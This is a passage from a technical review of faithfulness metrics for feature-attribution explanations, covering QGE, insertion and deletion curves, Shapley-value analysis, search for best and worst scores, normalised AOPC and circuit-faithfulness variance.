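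Top-k intersection counts how many of the k highest-ranked pixels fall inside the region. The inverse's top k pixels are the original's bottom k. If k is a small share of the image, the positions of the bottom pixels depend very little on those of the top pixels, so the inverse's score is hardly more informative than a random explanation's. Relevance rank accuracy has the same problem, but less severely, because it sets k to the number of pixels in the region.

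Faithfulness correlation shows almost no gain because it computes each score from random subsets of pixels. The experiments used the Quantus implementation, which draws 100 subsets by default, so each score has a standard error of about 0.1. On a large image, the true scores of random attributions vary much less than that (by about 0.005 if the pixels act independently). The order of the measured scores is therefore almost entirely noise, and a second run with new subsets cannot reproduce it.

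Drawing more subsets is a better remedy than using the same subsets for both runs, because it also makes the original score more accurate. With evenly spread attributions, using the same subsets would make the inverse's correlation almost exactly the negative of the original's, so the gain would be close to 0.5. But QGE would then preserve the ordering of the original scores, including any errors caused by noise.

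### Software and later use

Eiras-Franco and colleagues state that Quantus implements QGE for a wide variety of metrics. A proposed change to the toolkit, Quantus' *XAI Inverse Estimation*, received favourable reviews in 2024. However, QGE is missing from the metric list reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, an entry in an index of open-source software, and from the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. The notes run up to version 0.6.0, from July 2025, which is the latest version according to pepy.tech's *quantus*, a page of download statistics. Anyone planning to use QGE should check that their version includes it.

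Other research groups do not seem to have published applications of QGE so far, so the evidence for it comes from its developers' own experiments. Reversing a ranking and running an existing metric a second time takes only a few lines of code. Writing that code oneself also makes it easier to control how the comparison handles ties and absolute values.

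## Why reversing the ranking works, and when it misleads

For pixel-flipping, QGE is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Written out, with Tₘ for the top m features and division by D, this is

QGE = (1/D) × Σ [ v(Tₘ) − v(N∖Tₘ) ], summed over m from 0 to D.

This is the area between the insertion and deletion curves. Other researchers described it up to ten years earlier. Its formula shows which models it suits.

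### The same area under other names

In an appendix to their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues define the area between perturbation curves as the average output when the least relevant regions of an image are removed first, minus the average output when the most relevant are removed first. They used it mainly to compare ways of removing pixels. With LRP as the explanation method, they tried replacing pixels in SUN397 scenes with two kinds of random noise, replacing them with the average colour, and blurring them. Both kinds of noise gave much larger areas than the other two methods, and blurring hardly affected the classifier even in relevant regions. They point out that the area depends on the heatmap, the classifier and the replacement, so a large QGE isn't due to the explanation alone.

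Their measure equals QGE, up to averaging and scaling, only if removal continues until nothing is left. An evaluator who stops after removing 15% of the image is instead comparing images that lack their highest-ranked regions with images that lack their lowest-ranked ones.

Zhou and Shah's averaged comprehensiveness minus averaged sufficiency is the same area. The symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues is too, and they note that later papers had not adopted the version in Samek's appendix.

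QGE is new in its use with other metrics, though Eiras-Franco and colleagues saw the largest gains on metrics whose random average is already known. Comprehensiveness for the top k features, which the published experiments do not include, would be a better candidate because its random average depends on the model. Its QGE is the output without the bottom k features minus the output without the top k.

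### Whether the area depends less on the replacement

Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain because insertion and deletion rankings depended so much on how features were removed. Let R be the average output when features are removed in random order. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, an explanation can beat R by at most 1 − R on insertion and by at most R on deletion. Replacement values that lower the output quickly make R small, which leaves deletion little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. Values that lower it slowly make R large, which limits insertion in the same way. In their experiments, the separation between explanation methods correlated with R at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for insertion.

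Adding the two advantages gives (insertion − R) + (R − deletion), so R cancels, leaving insertion − deletion. Across the 40 setups, this combined score produced 7 different rankings of the methods, compared with 17 for deletion and 23 for insertion. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's combined score across the setups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for deletion and 0.0128 for insertion.

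Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 explanation methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as its two parts. They think the earlier test looked consistent because its replacements removed too little information. This is only partly convincing, because one of those replacements, patches from other training images, steeply lowered the output for the original class. However, they measure removal by how far the scores for all classes fall. Such patches add evidence for other classes, so they may remove little information by that measure even though the original class's output drops steeply. The number of methods probably matters too. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways and 12 in 479 million, so the same amount of shuffling produces many more distinct rankings.

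Subtraction cannot completely remove the dependence on the replacement. Picard and colleagues prove, for zero replacement and for added noise, that the same ranking is best for both insertion and deletion on a linear model. That ranking depends on the replacement, so the ranking with the best difference does too. For email A, the ranking "prize", "free", "click" has a QGE of 0.10 under zero replacement. Under average replacement, its insertion score is 0.575 and its deletion score is 0.625, so its QGE is −0.05. Subtraction corrects for how far a replacement lowers the curves overall, but not for the change in what the email is compared with.

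### What the subtraction cancels

The rest of the explanation follows from the definitions, without any experiment. Any value function splits into two parts:

odd part: [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ] / 2
even part: [ v(S) + v(N∖S) ] / 2

Swapping S for its complement changes the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part the same. Each term in the formula for QGE is twice the odd part at Tₘ, so QGE does not depend on the even part. If two models have the same odd part, any given ranking has the same QGE on both, even if its pixel-flipping scores differ.

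Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values ignore the even part too. If v is even, the contribution of feature i to a set S is the negative of its contribution to the set of all other features outside S. The Shapley formula gives these two sets equal weight, so the contributions cancel.

The connection is closest when features interact at most in pairs. Let bᵢⱼ be the extra output when features i and j are both present, beyond the sum of their separate effects. It is negative if the two are redundant and positive if they need each other. The Shapley value gives half of bᵢⱼ to each feature. Now compare a set S with its complement. If both features are in S, the whole of bᵢⱼ counts towards v(S). If both are outside, it counts towards v(N∖S). If one is in each, it counts towards neither, and the two halves in the Shapley values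 cancel. Therefore

v(S) − v(N∖S) = (sum of φᵢ inside S) − (sum of φᵢ outside S).

A feature with rank r, where 1 is the most important, is inside Tₘ for D + 1 − r values of m and outside for the other r. Adding up the terms gives

QGE = (1/D) × Σ (D + 1 − 2rᵢ) φᵢ.

The weights fall steadily from D − 1 for the top feature to −(D − 1) for the bottom one, so QGE is highest when the explanation ranks the features by their Shapley values. For such a model, QGE measures agreement with the Shapley ranking, even if the explanation was meant to show something else.

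This may explain part of the lead that Shapley values had over LRP in the tests by Blücher and colleagues, because the scores there were symmetric relevance gains. (The match isn't exact, because they computed the Shapley values from the logarithm of the output.)

Real models also have interactions among three or more features, so QGE depends on more than the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an existing estimator that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. It did very well on most of the tree-based models, but its mean squared error was about 35 times that of their own estimator on a language model and about 40 times on an image model. The Shapley formula for QGE is therefore probably more accurate for tables and tree-based models than for deep networks.

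### Redundant features

Even when the Shapley formula is exact, QGE can put explanations in the wrong order. Take a model with three features and these outputs:

v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 0.6, v(3) = 0.3,
v(1, 2) = 0.7, v(1, 3) = v(2, 3) = 0.9, v(1, 2, 3) = 1.

Features 1 and 2 are largely redundant. Either alone gives 0.6, but adding the other contributes only 0.1 more. Feature 3 always adds 0.3. The only interaction is b₁₂ = −0.5, and the Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3.

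| Ranking | Score q | Inverse's score | QGE | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1 | **0.833** | 0.833 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 | 0.767 | 0.733 | **0.033** | −0.011 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | −0.033 | −0.044 |

The average score is 0.778. The ranking 1, 3, 2 has the best possible score, but its QGE of 0 suggests that it is only average. The ranking 1, 2, 3 scores slightly below average but has the highest QGE, so a user who relied on QGE would choose it over the best explanation.

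When two features are redundant, a good insertion ranking puts one early, then features that add new information, and the duplicate last. Reversing this order only swaps the duplicates, so the inverse ranking is just as good and the gap between the two scores disappears.

With pairwise interactions, the part of the score that QGE misses has an exact form:

q = c + QGE/2 − (1/2D) × Σ bᵢⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|,

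where the sum runs over pairs of features and c is the same for every ranking. If bᵢⱼ is negative, q rises as the two features move apart in the ranking. If bᵢⱼ is positive, q rises as they move together, because neither does much until the other arrives. Reversing a ranking leaves all these distances unchanged, so QGE cannot detect them. In the example, the last term adds 0.167 to the score of 1, 3, 2 but only 0.083 to that of 1, 2, 3.

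Redundancy is common, as in the film review with "great", "superb" and "beautiful", or a photograph with snow in many patches. A smooth heatmap gives neighbouring patches similar values, so it tends to rank redundant patches next to each other. QGE would then overstate how well the heatmap does on insertion.

QGE can reasonably be defended as a compromise between insertion and deletion. The ranking 1, 2, 3 is the best one for deletion, because the output falls quickly only when both duplicates are removed early. Someone may want an explanation to show both what was enough for the output and what the output depended on, and the difference between the insertion and deletion scores is a sensible way to combine the two. But QGE is then a separate metric with its own best ranking, and it no longer estimates where an explanation stands on the original metric.

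### Reversed pairs in random sampling

Half of QGE can also be written as

QGE/2 = q(e) − [ q(e) + q(e_inv) ] / 2.

QGE uses the average score of an explanation and its inverse to estimate the average over all rankings. Statisticians have long used similar pairs to reduce the error of random samples, a method called antithetic sampling. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) applies it to Shapley values by pairing each random order of the features with its reverse. The reverse is the most different order because it switches the relative order of every pair of features.

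Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that averaging each feature's contributions over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values if features interact at most in pairs. In the three-feature model, features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the order 1, 2, 3, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the reverse order. The averages, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, are the exact Shapley values. The two pixel-flipping runs behind a QGE already contain all the outputs needed, so an evaluator can compute this estimate of the Shapley values without more model calls. If a second order and its reverse give different averages, the model must have interactions among three or more features.

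Pairing also helps the regression behind Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs on random sets of features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why by proving that if each set is paired with its complement, the linear fit gives the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes every pairwise interaction.

But pairing does not always help. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, uses reversed orders to divide a simulated climate response among 14 factors, and gives the condition. If σ² is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between the results for an order and its reverse, the average of K pairs has variance

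σ²(1 + ρ) / 2K,

compared with σ²/2K for 2K independent orders. Pairing reduces the error only if ρ is negative, and a positive ρ makes it worse.

The same correlation determines how well QGE works. Over all possible rankings, q and the inverse's score have the same variance, and it follows that

correlation between QGE and q = √[ (1 − ρ) / 2 ],

where ρ is now the correlation between the scores of a ranking and its inverse. In an additive model ρ is −1, so QGE is perfect. If ρ is 0, the correlation is 0.71, exactly what one newly drawn random ranking achieves. In the three-feature example ρ is 0.79, because a ranking that separates the duplicates has an inverse that does so too, and QGE does much worse than a random ranking.

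A compromise is to draw a random ranking, score it and its reverse, and subtract the average of the two scores from q. This takes two extra runs instead of one. Because the pair is independent of the explanation, its average is an unbiased estimate of the true average, regardless of how the features interact. The table compares how well the references preserve the order of q. The ρ values for real data come from the Kendall's tau values in the previous section, assuming the scores are roughly normal.

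| Correlation ρ between a ranking's score and its inverse's | QGE | One random ranking | Two random rankings | Random ranking and its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (additive model) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| −0.6 (Avila, MNIST) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| −0.4 (ImageNet, blocks) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 (ImageNet, single pixels) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.79 (three-feature example) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

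On Avila, the reversed pair is only slightly better than QGE and needs an extra run, so QGE is more efficient. The pair's average is about as accurate as the average of five independent rankings. The pair is never much worse than a single random ranking, even in the three-feature example, so it is the safer choice when ρ is unknown. Several explanations of one output can also share the same pair, which preserves their exact order.

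### Why QGE is centred on zero

Reversing a ranking flips the sign of its QGE, so QGE values are centred on zero for any deterministic metric that depends only on the ranking, even a useless one. This centring is therefore not evidence that a QGE of zero means an average score.

For example, suppose a metric gives a ranking 1 if "click" comes first and 0 otherwise, without running the spam filter. QGE is 1 for the two rankings with "click" first, −1 for the two with "click" last and 0 for the two with it in the middle. These values are centred on zero, but the average score is 1/3, so the two rankings with a QGE of 0 have a below-average score of 0.

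Better evidence would be the share of rankings for which the sign of QGE correctly indicates whether the score is above or below average. In the three-feature example, the sign is correct for only two of the six rankings, even though the distribution is again perfectly symmetric.

### A cheap check

The first check needs no extra runs. In an additive model, the average ranking traces a straight line from the empty input to the full one, so the average score is known from those two outputs alone. For email A, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7 is 0.4, the average of all six rankings. In such a model, an evaluator could subtract this midpoint from q and wouldn't need the inverse at all. (When dividing by D instead of D + 1, multiply the midpoint by (D + 1)/D.)

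If the average score of an explanation and its inverse is far from this midpoint, the features interact and QGE may mislead. For the ranking 1, 2, 3 in the three-feature model, the average is 0.75 and the midpoint is 0.667. An average near the midpoint is weaker evidence that the features don't interact, because the effects of redundant pairs and of pairs that work only together can cancel out.

The second check is to score a few random rankings of the same features. Their average score, r̄, estimates the true average directly, so the evaluator can check whether q − r̄ and QGE/2 roughly agree. With ten random rankings, the standard error of r̄ is about a third of the standard deviation of the scores, which is small enough to catch a serious mistake but not to decide a close case. If q − r̄ and QGE/2 clearly disagree, q − r̄ is more reliable.

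This check needs only a sample of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs, for example, an evaluator can test five random rankings and their reverses on each of 20 inputs, which takes 200 runs. This estimates ρ to within about 0.1 if the evaluator first subtracts each input's own average and ρ is similar from input to input. If ρ is around −0.6 or lower, QGE is a reasonable choice for the other 980 inputs, at one extra run each. If ρ is near zero or positive, it is better to use two extra runs per input, one for a random ranking and one for its reverse. The sample should include the real explanations as well as the random rankings, because QGE can be misleading for a method that consistently places redundant features side by side, even where it isn't for random rankings.

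## Finding the best and worst possible scores

Random rankings and inverse explanations estimate the middle of the distribution over explanations, so they show whether an explanation is better than average but not how much better it could be. In a 2022 test on a sentiment classifier, Zhou and Shah scored explanations by averaged comprehensiveness minus averaged sufficiency. Random rankings scored 0.006, plain gradients scored 0.218, and rankings found by a search scored 0.720. Gradients therefore improved on random rankings by less than a third as much as the rankings from the search did.

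### Beam search

The averaged metrics and pixel-flipping are sums with one term per step, and each term depends only on which features the ranking has placed so far. A search can therefore build a ranking from the top and keep a running total:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend it with each of the D features in turn, run the model on the altered inputs, and record the D totals.
3. Keep the B partial rankings with the best totals. B is the beam width.
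4. Extend each of these with every feature it does not yet contain, update the totals, and again keep the best B.
5. Repeat until the rankings are complete, and return the best one.

With B = 1, this is a greedy search, which always takes the best next feature. Zhou and Shah used B = 100 on sentences from film reviews:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Difference (higher) |
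|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The difference between the insertion and deletion scores equals QGE up to a constant factor, so reversing the best ranking gives the worst one, and a single search finds both. For insertion or deletion alone, finding the worst score requires a second search that keeps the worst totals.

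At width 100, the search scores about 16,000 partial rankings for a sentence of 19 words, the average length, while QGE takes two runs of the metric, or 38 model calls. The search still took slightly less time than producing an explanation with LIME, at 4.37 seconds per sentence against 4.75. At width 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached 0.697.

For short inputs, one can find the exact maximum with far fewer model calls than the number of rankings suggests. The best way to arrive at a set of features S does not depend on what comes after it, so for insertion

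best(S) = v(S) + max over i in S of best(S∖{i}).

This requires one model call for each set of features, or 2^D calls for D features. Twelve features can be ranked in 479 million ways but form only 4,096 sets, and twenty features form about a million sets.

For longer inputs, a search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, because beam search can discard the best ranking if its advantage appears only in later steps. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved on greedy search for images with 64 segments. Its method samples many sets of segments of a fixed size, shifts the sampling towards sets that score well, and starts the greedy ranking from the best set. On one image classifier, this raised the average insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868, with fewer model calls than greedy search alone.

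### Normalising by the reachable range

The best and worst possible scores matter most when comparing models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found eleven studies in leading venues that compared faithfulness between models using the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), another name for averaged comprehensiveness. The paper uses four toy models to show why such comparisons can mislead. Each model has four features and outputs 1 when all are present. The last column, added for this report, shows where a score of 0.65 falls in each model's range.

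| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Position of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for features 1 to 4 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| Adds 0.7 for feature 1 **or** 2, and 0.3 for 3 **or** 4 | 0.325 | 0.600 | out of reach |
| Adds 0.7 for features 1 **and** 2, and 0.3 for 3 **and** 4 | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0 |

The first model relies on several features, so even a perfectly correct attribution reaches only 0.75. The second depends mostly on one feature, so its output collapses at the first step if the ranking is good. In the third, each feature has a substitute, so the output falls later. In the fourth, losing one feature also disables its partner.

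Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest.) The correct attributions for the first two models now both score 1. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly optimal for the first and poor for the second.

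Normalising, like subtracting a shared random reference, keeps the explanations of a single output in the same order, but it can greatly change the order of models. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, a set of news articles, Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised orders was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explanation methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across their datasets, but it reversed for sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the order of models did not change and tau for explanation methods was 0.86.

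Normalising can change the ranking of methods only when scores are averaged across inputs, because inputs with a narrow range then count for more. If an input's range is close to zero, as for the untrained Avila network, reporting that input separately is safer.

The exact version tries all D! rankings of a text's D features, and Edin and colleagues ran it only on texts of up to 12 words. The beam version, with beam width B, takes roughly B × D² model calls to find both the best and worst scores. A width of 5 was enough for most datasets, and a text with a hundred features took about a minute on a fast graphics processor. AG-News needed a width of 1,000, although its articles had a median length of 37 words. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG-News matter only when removed together, but they did not test this. The best and worst scores do not depend on the explanation, so an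 evaluator can reuse them for every explanation method.

### What happens when the search stops short

If the search misses the true maximum, the estimated range is too narrow and the normalised score is too high. LIME's score of 0.649 is 93% of the best score found at width 1, but 90% of the best found at width 100. If the true maximum were 0.75, LIME's score would be 87% of the maximum.

The error can be much larger when features are redundant. In the third toy model, removing any one feature changes nothing, so a greedy search has to break a four-way tie. Suppose it picks feature 3. The best next step is feature 4, then features 1 and 2, which gives an AOPC of (0 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.4 instead of the true maximum of 0.6. The ranking 1, 3, 2, 4 has an AOPC of 0.425. Its correct normalised score is 0.36, but using 0.4 as the maximum gives 1.33.

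Edin and colleagues guard against this by doubling the beam width until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. In this example, a beam of width 2 could still fail by keeping features 3 and 4 and then storing that pair in both orders. A beam of width 4 finds the right answer. With one more redundant pair of features, widths 1, 2 and 4 could all give the same wrong limit.

Missing the true minimum, by contrast, makes normalised scores too low. If the search falls equally short at both ends, scores in the upper half of the range come out too high and those in the lower half too low. A score above 1 or below 0 shows that the search missed the true maximum or minimum. Counting every explanation already scored as a candidate for both limits partly corrects these errors without any extra scoring.

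### Training a network to maximise the score

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, from October 2026, trains a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce high-scoring rankings for one fixed classifier, which avoids a new search for every input. In each training step, Ra-NEM ranks the pixels of an image, keeps the top k for a randomly chosen k, and replaces the rest. Training then adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. The insertion score is the average of that probability over all values of k. Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, so the method adds random noise to the attributions and uses a smooth threshold when computing gradients.

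The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet images. Replaced pixels are blurred for insertion and set to zero for deletion. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the classifier's output on the masked image. NEMt is an earlier trained explainer.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
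| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Training took 700 to 980 seconds per classifier. After that, each explanation took 2 to 5 milliseconds, compared with 9 to 17 seconds for RISE. The paper presents its method as the first to optimise the two curves directly. However, Zhou and Shah's search had maximised the difference between them in 2022, and Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues had trained an explainer on both curves by April 2026, in *Learn to Rank*.

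Trained explainers are fast, but their scores are poor estimates of the maximum. On VGG16, Ra-NEM fell 0.137 short of a score that another method had already reached. Schinagl and colleagues also found considerable room for improvement when they let their explainer adjust to each image with three extra gradient steps. Its average insertion score rose from 0.611 to 0.649 and its deletion score fell from 0.138 to 0.122, while the time per image rose from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

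### Whether an optimised explanation exploits the metric

The standard objection to searching for the best and worst scores is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people optimise it. A search might find words whose removal happens to disrupt the model's prediction, and rank them above the words the model relies on.

Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. The searched rankings did well on other metrics, but were not always best. Removing words in the searched order flipped the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME, but LIME agreed better with the effects of removing single words (rank correlation 0.527 against 0.438). They also added random noise to the rankings, which should ruin a score that depends on a few lucky combinations. The searched rankings' scores fell slightly more than the others' on some metrics,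 but they still scored best on comprehensiveness under heavy noise.

In the most independent test, Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the reviews and inserted text that revealed the new label, so an accurate model had to use that text. When they inserted single words, the search and LIME both found all of them. When they inserted sentences into one class only, the search ranked 92% of the planted words at the top and LIME ranked 84%. When they inserted sentences into both classes, LIME ranked 72% at the top and the search ranked 67%.

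They reply that anyone who accepts a metric as the measure of quality has no reason to prefer a lower-scoring explanation, and that preferring one amounts to objecting to the metric. This would answer the objection if people took metrics to be exact, but most treat them as rough indicators, which are least trustworthy at the extreme scores a search looks for. The results with planted evidence fit this reading, since the search clearly beat LIME on the metric it optimized but was only about as good as LIME at finding what the model used.

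Strange inputs probably account for part of the scores found by search. Hase and colleagues gave each method a budget of about 1,000 model passes, and trying random sets of words beat LIME on sufficiency, where lower is better, in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, their best search reached a sufficiency of −1.65 percentage points with an ordinary model, meaning that the model was more confident given a few words than given the whole text. With a model trained on incomplete texts, the same search reached 14.16. Two models can have different ranges for other reasons, and Edin and colleagues list this study among the eleven, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the search exploiting strange inputs.

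Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores depend on inputs that no user would submit. They wrapped a classifier in a program that recognises texts with missing words and changes the output only for those. The explanations and the accuracy on full film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. Because the wrapper manipulates the model rather than the explanation, this result does not show that the search is flawed. But it does show that the maximum score depends partly on how the model handles texts with missing words. Normalising would not reveal the manipulation, because the wrapper brings the chosen explanation close to the best possible score.

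Optimising one metric can also harm a closely related one. When Gu and colleagues raised the insertion score on a ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848, the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Schinagl and colleagues try to limit such effects by ranking regions of varying size during training, so that their explainer cannot exploit individual pixels, and by penalising isolated peaks.

The objection shows that a high score on the optimised metric is no evidence in favour of a searched explanation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains attributions for language models on a faithfulness objective, concedes that the good score in its own test on an image "merely validates" that the algorithm works there. Searched explanations are not necessarily bad, and on Zhou and Shah's evidence they are about as good as LIME's. The objection also applies to using the maximum score as a reference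 point, because if the best score comes from confusing the model, a sound explanation will look further from ideal than it is.

### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worthwhile for finding out how much a score could improve, or for comparing models. It also makes sense for a single important decision, such as a disputed loan refusal, where a few thousand model calls are acceptable. With up to about 20 features, it is better to compute the best and worst scores exactly.

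For a large image dataset, searching a sample of the images is usually enough. Greedy search over 64 segments took Gu and colleagues about 4,080 model calls per image, compared with 128 for QGE, so searching 50 images takes about as many model calls as computing QGE for 1,600. Each maximum also holds for only one way of removing features, so an evaluator who reports results under two replacements needs a separate search for each. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings depended on what replaced the removed features as much for a vision transformer as for a ResNet50.

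## Estimating how quality varies across inputs

Placing one explanation among its alternatives does not show how often a method explains badly. A lender that sends out thousands of refusal notices needs the distribution across inputs, which it can estimate from a sample:

1. Draw inputs at random from those the system will face in use. If one person supplies several inputs, as with repeated scans of a patient, draw people rather than inputs.
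2. Score each explanation relative to the alternatives for its own input, using the inverse explanation or a few random rankings, and put the results on a common scale.
3. Score some of the explanations more than once, to measure the noise.
4. Report the median, a low quantile such as the 10th percentile, and the share of inputs below a threshold chosen in advance, as well as the mean.

The measured quality of explanations depends on the population, even when the model stays the same. Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two groups with different mixes of high and low earners, and measured how often people with the same explanation got the same prediction. Anchors, which explains predictions with if-then rules, scored highest in one group (0.93), and SHAP scored highest in the other (0.89).

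### Failures that an average hides

A mean can hide a few terrible explanations, so *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) uses the share of inputs whose explanation error exceeds a chosen threshold.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) reports the share of test inputs on which an explanation fails a check. An explanation passes if changing the feature with the largest attribution moves the prediction more than changing the feature with the smallest. SHAP and LIME each failed on 6% of inputs in a housing dataset, but in a wine dataset SHAP failed on 26% and LIME on 20%. Random attributions would fail about half the time.

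Stronger evidence comes from research on circuits, which are small parts of a language model that supposedly carry out one task. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retests a well-known circuit in GPT-2. The circuit should favour "Mary" over "John" as the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score is the circuit's preference for the right name as a percentage of the full model's.

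The circuit's discoverers had reported an average score of 87%. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the correct name was the second of the two than when it was the first, a difference not visible in the overall average.

### Dividing by small numbers

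The outliers do not mean that the circuit's output was hundreds of times too strong in any ordinary sense. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace them mainly to the division. They define

unfaithfulness = | 1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect) |,

where the effect is how far the output moves towards the right answer when the prompt changes from one that calls for the wrong answer to one that calls for the right one. Suppose the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.46. The unfaithfulness is 0.08. If the full model's effect is only 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.042, the two differ by the same 0.04, but the unfaithfulness is 20.

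Wu and colleagues found this pattern on prompts that test whether GPT-2 matches verbs to singular or plural nouns. Unfaithfulness was usually highest where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be small there. For one prompt, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections to around 80 as they added more connections.

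A second mechanism makes these prompts look even worse. When the model's effect is weak, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, but the many minor ones contribute nearly as much. A circuit of fixed size leaves out the minor connections, so it misses a larger share of the total.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They recommend dividing the sum of the circuit's effects over all prompts by the sum of the full model's effects, so that prompts with tiny effects hardly count. This deals with the outliers but lets errors cancel. If the full model's effect is 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit's is 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, the ratio of the sums is 1, a perfect score. Reporting the distribution of each prompt's difference between the two effects avoids both problems, because it involves no division and doesn't let errors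 cancel.

Some failures are also large in absolute terms. In one test, Wu and colleagues applied a circuit found on one prompt to another prompt. The full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12, but with this circuit it favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

### Putting different inputs on one scale

Raw QGE values involve no division, but they aren't comparable between inputs either, because the spread of possible scores varies. In the spam filter, the best possible ranking has a QGE of 0.10 for email A and 0.20 for email B, so a threshold of 0.15 would reject a perfect explanation of email A. Eiras-Franco and colleagues do not rescale QGE because they compare explanations of the same output.

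The table shows three possible divisors, applied to the best ranking of each email.

| QGE divided by | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| total change in output, v(N) − v(∅) | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| standard deviation of QGE over all rankings | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| largest QGE that any ranking reaches | 1 | 1 |

The total change in output is the easiest divisor to compute but doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how evenly the features share that change. Dividing by the standard deviation shows how far the explanation stands out from its alternatives. Dividing by the largest reachable QGE shows how much the explanation could still improve, which is usually what a threshold for poor explanations should measure.

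A standard deviation estimated from ten random rankings is typically off by about a quarter. That error alone would make some ordinary explanations look unusually good or bad.

The Shapley values φᵢ estimated from the two pixel-flipping runs behind a QGE give both divisors without any more model calls. If features interact at most in pairs,

largest QGE = (1/D) × Σ (D + 1 − 2rᵢ) φᵢ, with the features ranked by φᵢ;

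standard deviation of QGE = √[ (D + 1)/(3D) × Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)² ],

where φ̄ is the average Shapley value. (If the pixel-flipping score divides by D + 1, multiply both by D/(D + 1).) With more complicated interactions, errors in the estimated Shapley values tend to inflate both divisors, which makes explanations look worse than they are. Comparing the formulas with a search or a large set of random rankings on a few inputs would show how serious this is.

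The number of features also matters when inputs differ in length, as texts do. Under the same assumption, QGE divided by its standard deviation cannot exceed √(D − 1), which is 3 for a text of ten words and 7 for one of fifty. A long text can therefore get a much higher standardised value than a short one for an equally good explanation. Dividing QGE by its largest reachable value instead avoids this.

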